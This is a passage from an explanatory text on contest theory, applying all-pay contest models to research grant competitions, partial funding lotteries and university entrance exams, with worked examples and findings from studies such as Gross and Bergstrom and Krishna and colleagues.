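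Overexertion would have a clearer effect. Suppose that a tenth of the applicants in that contest always work for 100 hours, whatever their valuation, and that everyone else responds correctly. Those who always work 100 hours win a third of the grants, the cutoff for everyone else rises from 70 to 78 hours, and fewer of the people who value a grant most get one. We cannot tell from laboratory results how common such applicants are in real competitions, where people put in weeks of work instead of a few dollars and few get 40 attempts to learn.

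## Grant competitions and university admissions

A national grant call and a university entrance exam are both large contests with a fixed number of winners, so the theory predicts a threshold in each. Scientists write proposals mostly in time they would otherwise spend on the research that the funder wants, whereas students may learn something useful while preparing for an exam.

### A threshold for research proposals

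*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) adapts Moldovanu and Sela's model to a call with many applicants. The funder supports a share p of them, called the payline. Each scientist has a project of scientific value v, which the funder cannot observe, and prepares a proposal of strength x. Preparing it displaces research worth g(v)·h(x). The function h rises with x because stronger proposals take more work, and g falls as v rises because good ideas are easier to write up. Writing also sharpens the idea, which makes up for a share k of the lost research.

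A grant brings the scientist the value of the project and a career reward v₀, such as prestige or promotion. If η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins, the average payoff is

(v₀ + v)·η(x) − (1 − k)·g(v)·h(x).

Dividing by (1 − k)·g(v) turns this into an ordinary all-pay contest, just as dividing by the cost of effort did in the first section. Effort is h(x), and the valuation is (v₀ + v)/((1 − k)·g(v)), which rises with v. If the panel judges perfectly, the limit for large contests applies, with a cutoff at

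v* = F⁻¹(1 − p),

where F is the distribution of project values. Scientists with projects below v* stay out. All the others write proposals of the same strength x*, which satisfies

(1 − k)·g(v*)·h(x*) = v₀ + v*.

The scientist at the cutoff therefore gives up exactly as much as a grant is worth.

### Why a low payline wastes research

Gross and Bergstrom measure the gain to science as the value of the funded projects minus the research lost to writing proposals. They leave out career rewards, which benefit only the scientist. In their main example, project values range from 0.25 to 1, with distribution function F(v) = 1 − (16/9)(1 − v)², so low values are the most common. Writing a proposal of quality x for a project of value v takes x²/v away from research, but a third of that is recovered because writing improves the scientist's ideas. They chose these numbers for illustration rather than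 estimating them from data. With perfect judging, this example gives the following amounts per grant.

| Payline | Value of the average funded project | Research lost to writing | Net gain | Net gain with a career reward of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.19 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.25 |

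A lower payline selects better projects, but the research lost to proposal writing rises faster than the projects' value. When only a tiny share of applicants win, the cutoff project is nearly as good as the best one. The applicant at the cutoff spends effort worth the whole grant to win it, and the other winners, whose projects are barely better, spend almost as much. A contest with a single award has no threshold, as an earlier section showed, but the contestants' total effort still uses up the prize's value. Career rewards increase the loss because scientists also spend research time competing for prestige, which adds nothing to science.

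The gain vanishes only if project values have an upper limit. Suppose instead that the chance that a project is worth more than v falls as 1/v², and that the cost of writing does not depend on v. The average funded project is then worth twice as much as the cutoff project at any payline. Without career rewards, half of the value is left after writing costs, however few grants there are. A funder who expects a few projects to be worth vastly more than the rest therefore has a stronger case for a very selective competition.

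### Panels that make mistakes

Real panels can usually tell a weak proposal from a strong one but struggle to rank the strong ones. Gross and Bergstrom build this into the model with a formula linking a proposal's true rank to the rank the panel gives it. In their main example, when awards are very scarce, an applicant's chance of winning is proportional to the tenth power of their percentile. The best applicant has 11 times the average chance, and one at the 90th percentile has 3.8 times.

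When judging is imperfect, no amount of work makes a grant certain, and a slightly better proposal raises the chance only a little, so scientists with excellent projects stop working on their proposals sooner. A single award among many applicants brings a net gain of 0.18, about the same as perfect judging with a payline of 15 per cent. With the career reward there is still a loss, but it is 0.05 instead of 0.25.

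Noise also turns the threshold into a smooth rise in effort, as in the earlier large contest with luck, so many scientists write serious proposals and lose. With perfect judging and well-informed applicants, nearly everyone who wrote a serious proposal would get a grant. Actual competitions look more like the noisy case. At the US National Science Foundation, the success rate fell from 27 per cent in 2002 to between 20 and 22 per cent in 2004–2008, according to *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* (Roebber and Schultz, 2011).

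Token efforts by people who knew they had little chance are unlikely to explain failed proposals in general, because researchers report spending so much time on them. *Assessing health research grant applications* reports that Australian researchers took 34 days on average to prepare a proposal, and that a Canadian study put the cost of an application at 40,000 Canadian dollars. If one proposal in five succeeds and each takes 34 days, applicants spend 170 days writing for every grant awarded. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of leading US universities which found that academics spent 8 per cent of their total time on proposals, or 19 per cent of the time they had for research.

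### Partial lotteries

In 2016 Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall proposed that panels decide only which proposals deserve funding, and that a lottery then pick the winners from among them. By 2019 at least three funders used such partial lotteries for riskier, more exploratory research: New Zealand's Health Research Council, New Zealand's Science for Technological Innovation programme, and the Volkswagen Foundation.

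Let q be the lottery line, the share of applicants who qualify for the draw, and let p be the share who receive grants, which depends on the funder's budget. A place in the draw is worth p/q of a grant, so each applicant is willing to give up only p/q as much research as they would for a guaranteed grant. The same people qualify as would win a competition with a payline of q. There are q/p of them for each grant, so the two factors cancel, and the research lost per grant is the same as in that competition, whatever the funder's budget.

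Suppose 15 per cent of applicants get grants through a draw among the best 45 per cent. Each qualifier has a one-in-three chance and spends a third as much on the proposal as a certain grant would justify. In the example with perfect judging, the average funded project is worth 0.66 instead of 0.81, but the research lost per grant falls from 0.63 to 0.38. The net gain rises from 0.18 to 0.28, and when the career reward is included, a net loss of 0.04 becomes a net gain of 0.09. If the funder's budget halved, these amounts per grant would stay the same, but the net gain from an ordinary competition would shrink again. Gross and Bergstrom also find that a draw with several tiers, in which better proposals have better odds, gives results between those of a competition and a simple lottery.

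An open draw among all researchers would do even better with these numbers, because nobody would write a proposal and the average project would be worth 0.5. But the worst project in the example is still worth 0.25, and an open draw would probably attract people with no serious project. Gross and Bergstrom take the set of projects as given, so their model cannot show how large this effect would be.

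Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, let a planner choose any rule for awarding grants or places when applicants can spend effort to inflate their apparent merit. The planner wants to select the most deserving applicants but also cares about applicants' welfare. If the number of awards grows with the number of applicants, the best rule randomises only among those near the cutoff, who would otherwise work hardest to get across it. If there is one award and many applicants, the best rule randomises among the very best. They are almost equally deserving, so the lottery lowers quality only slightly and saves a good deal of effort. This lottery is narrower than one among all acceptable proposals.

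### What happens when funders shorten the form

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, applicants' costs depend on the value and number of grants, not on the format of the proposal. Gross and Bergstrom found no study comparing the efficiency of lotteries and competitions, but they cite two cases that fit the model's prediction. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its project grant application, and researchers then spent more time on their proposals, both individually and in total. In 2012 two divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced two competitions a year with one two-stage competition, partly to reduce applicants' workload. The total workload hardly changed, and the foundation later dropped the two-stage process. In interviews for *An in-depth exploration of researcher experiences of time and effort*, UK researchers described a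 similar experience. They had to settle much of the research design before the first stage, so having two stages made them do the work earlier without reducing it.

Another Australian scheme seems to contradict the prediction. In *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, Barnett, Herbert and colleagues (2015) studied four rounds of health services grants in Queensland between 2012 and 2013, with proposals of under 1,200 words. Applicants reported needing only seven days on average, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*.

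The theory of effort caps offers one way to reconcile these cases. A very short proposal may leave nothing to improve after a week. It then works like a hard cap, which always lowers contestants' total cost in a large contest. A form cut to half its length may still leave room for months of polishing. But the Queensland scheme also differed in subject and funder, and applicants estimated their own hours, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of length. All these cases are before-and-after comparisons or single schemes, without a control group.

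### Do losing applicants really pay?

Writing a proposal may be worth something even if the panel rejects it. Gross and Bergstrom represent this with k, the fraction of the work that is useful in itself. When k is higher, scientists write stronger proposals until the part of the work they cannot recover is as large as before. The research lost per grant in the table is therefore the same for every k below 1, but the total time spent on proposals rises with k. When k is a third, the total is 1.5 times the part they lose.

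Applicants can also send a rejected proposal to another funder. Under perfect judging, this option would not lower the common effort, because those who work are certain to win and never need to resubmit. With noisy panels, it means less work is wasted when a proposal is rejected, which should encourage scientists with middling projects to apply. Gross and Bergstrom suggest treating several funders, as a first approximation, as one competition with a higher payline. They expect resubmission to the same funder to have more complicated effects.

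If scientists can enter many competitions, they also choose how many proposals to write. Roebber and Schultz simulated a community in which half of the scientists wrote one proposal a year and usually paused while they had a grant, while the other half wrote one every six months whether or not they had one. A fifth of the reviewers were selfish and rejected anything better than their own work, and another fifth made random errors. With a target funding rate of 15 per cent, the first group won funding for 25 per cent of its proposals and the second for 10 per cent, and the second group got slightly less than half of the money. Once the rate fell below 10 to 15 per cent, submitting many proposals became the best way to stay funded.

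Roebber and Schultz simulated a British funder's rule that barred scientists from applying for a year if several of their proposals had been ranked poorly. The rule cut reviewers' work by 34 per cent, but it halved the success rate of scientists who wrote few proposals, because it removed mostly weak competitors from the group that wrote many. The simulation shows how a rule against repeated applications can backfire, but it is not an equilibrium model, because its scientists follow fixed habits and bear no explicit cost of writing.

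### Competing for university places

Brazil, China, South Korea and Turkey are among the countries that commonly fill university places by rank in a central exam. Universities differ in quality, so there is a cutoff for each of them. Suppose that students' valuations of a place at the best university are spread evenly between 0 and 100 weeks of study. The top 20 per cent of students get such a place, the next 30 per cent get one at a university worth half as much to everybody, and the rest get none. In the large-contest limit, the cutoffs are valuations of 80 and 50, and effort is a staircase:

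- Students below 50 do not prepare.
- Those between 50 and 80 study for 25 weeks, which is what the lesser place is worth to a student at 50.
- Those above 80 study for another 40 weeks, or 65 in total, because the better university is worth 40 weeks more than the other to a student at 80.

Aaron Bodoh-Creed and Brent Hickman studied such contests in *College Assignment as a Large Contest* (2018), but in their model studying also builds skills of lasting value. They compared an admissions contest that ignores race with the best outcome a planner could choose if the planner knew every student's ability, which no real admissions office does. In a calibrated version of the model, competition causes a loss equivalent to $91,795 of lifetime earnings in present value, though this figure depends on the calibration.

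Reserving places for a disadvantaged group changes who competes with whom. Suppose the 5,000 beginners and 5,000 established researchers from an earlier example are instead students competing for 3,000 equal places. The first group is disadvantaged and values a place at 0 to 50 weeks of study, while the second values it at 50 to 100 weeks. The cutoff is again 70 weeks, so nobody in the first group prepares. If each group has 1,500 places of its own, the cutoffs are 35 and 85 weeks. In the first group, 1,500 students study for 35 weeks. In the second, the 1,500 students with the highest valuations study for 85 weeks instead of 70, and another 1,500 stop studying.

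Cotton, Hickman and Price (2020), in *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation*, reached a similar result for universities that vary in quality and for study that is useful in itself. Stronger rivals make the strongest students work more and discourage the others. A quota gives the disadvantaged group weaker rivals, so most of its students work more but its best students work less.

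Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022) tested this in a field experiment with American schoolchildren, described in *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*. Pupils from two adjacent grades competed for money on a mathematics exam, and the experimenters tracked how much they practised on a website. They randomly assigned pupils to one of two versions. In one, both grades competed for the same prizes. In the other, the lower grade, which had a year less of mathematics, had its own proportional share of the prizes. Average study effort and exam results improved for most of the younger pupils with their own prizes. Because the pupils were competing on real results in a school subject, this is better evidence about studying than an experiment in which people spend tokens, although the prizes were small compared with a university place.

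### Pooling students so that everybody gains

Krishna and colleagues propose pooling exam results into bands of ranks and assigning each band's places by lottery. If the results in the example with two universities show only whether a student is in the top half, everyone in that half has a 40 per cent chance of a place at the best university and otherwise goes to the lesser one. This prospect is worth 70 per cent of a certain place at the best university, and the common effort becomes 35 weeks.

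| Student's valuation | Average payoff with exact ranks | Average payoff with one band |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 15 | 21 |
| 100 | 35 | 35 |

The strongest student has a worse chance of the best place but saves 30 weeks of study, and the two effects cancel exactly. Everybody else in the band gains, apart from the student at its lower edge, who breaks even either way. Krishna and colleagues prove that pooling a single band harms nobody if it does not harm the strongest student in it. Whether it harms that student depends on how many strong students the band contains, because they drive up each other's effort. If strong students were rarer, so that the top 20 per cent began at a valuation of 65 instead of 80, the strongest student's payoff would fall from 42.5 to 35. When ability within the band is spread evenly or concentrated towards the top, pooling harms nobody,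 however the universities differ in quality.

These gains are measured before the draw. A strong student who then gets a place at the lesser university may well wish the exam had reported exact ranks.

To see whether a real population meets the condition, Krishna and colleagues used data on Turkish applicants, who may retake the entrance exam every year. The estimation had three steps:

1. They inferred the value of a place at each rank from how often students with that rank chose to retake the exam. Even students with nearly perfect scores retook it, which implies that the very best places are worth much more than the next best.
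2. They inferred the cost of preparation from the choice between public, private and selective high schools, each with or without extra courses, by comparing how many students chose each option with the improvement in scores it brought.
3. They looked for the distribution of ability at which the observed scores would be the students' best choices in a large contest. This is the same idea as recovering valuations from efforts in an all-pay auction.

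By these estimates, pooling the lowest 52 per cent of scores would harm nobody, whatever the quality of the universities. Given the estimated values of places, the pooled band can extend to the lowest 63 per cent without harming anyone. Students in it would stop preparing and share its places by lot, and their average payoff would rise by 83 per cent. Students above the band would study as much as before and get the same places. The average payoff across all applicants would rise by 32 per cent.

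The theory behind these numbers leaves out luck in the exam and the option to retake it, although the Turkish system has both. Krishna and colleagues therefore simulated the same band in their model that includes both, and still found that students gained regardless of their standing before high school.

Krishna and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment with 602 participants of differing ability, who chose how much to spend on "virtual study materials". Pooling raised total payoffs by 18.9 per cent, compared with a predicted 20 per cent. Participants with low ability gained more than 70 per cent, slightly more than predicted. Those with high ability were predicted to be unaffected but lost 1.7 per cent on average, because some participants just above the band chose the draw instead of paying for a certain and better place. The researchers think that these participants may have liked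 leaving the result to chance. Because participants knew the score that each university required, the experiment tested whether people respond sensibly to known cutoffs, not whether they would find the cutoffs by competing.

### When studying is worth something

An entrance exam fits the all-pay assumption better than a grant call in that a single exam covers all universities, so students cannot spread their effort over separate contests. But losing is less harmful when students can retake the exam, because their earlier preparation still counts. In the Turkish model, each attempt has a cost for students who retake the exam, but they do not have to repeat their schooling.

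The value of the studying itself matters more. In the estimates, almost two-thirds of applicants would stop preparing, which is a pure gain only if the preparation taught them nothing useful. Krishna and colleagues define the cost of preparation net of any direct benefit. They think the model best suits the rote learning and test-taking practice that East Asian cram schools offer, and is less suited to admissions based on school grades or other activities that have their own benefits. In those cases, pooling would also remove some of the reason to learn. They add that even useful effort can be excessive, and cite a 2024 study of US admissions by Bodoh-Creed and Hickman, which allowed for productive effort and still found that most of the effort of most students was wasted.
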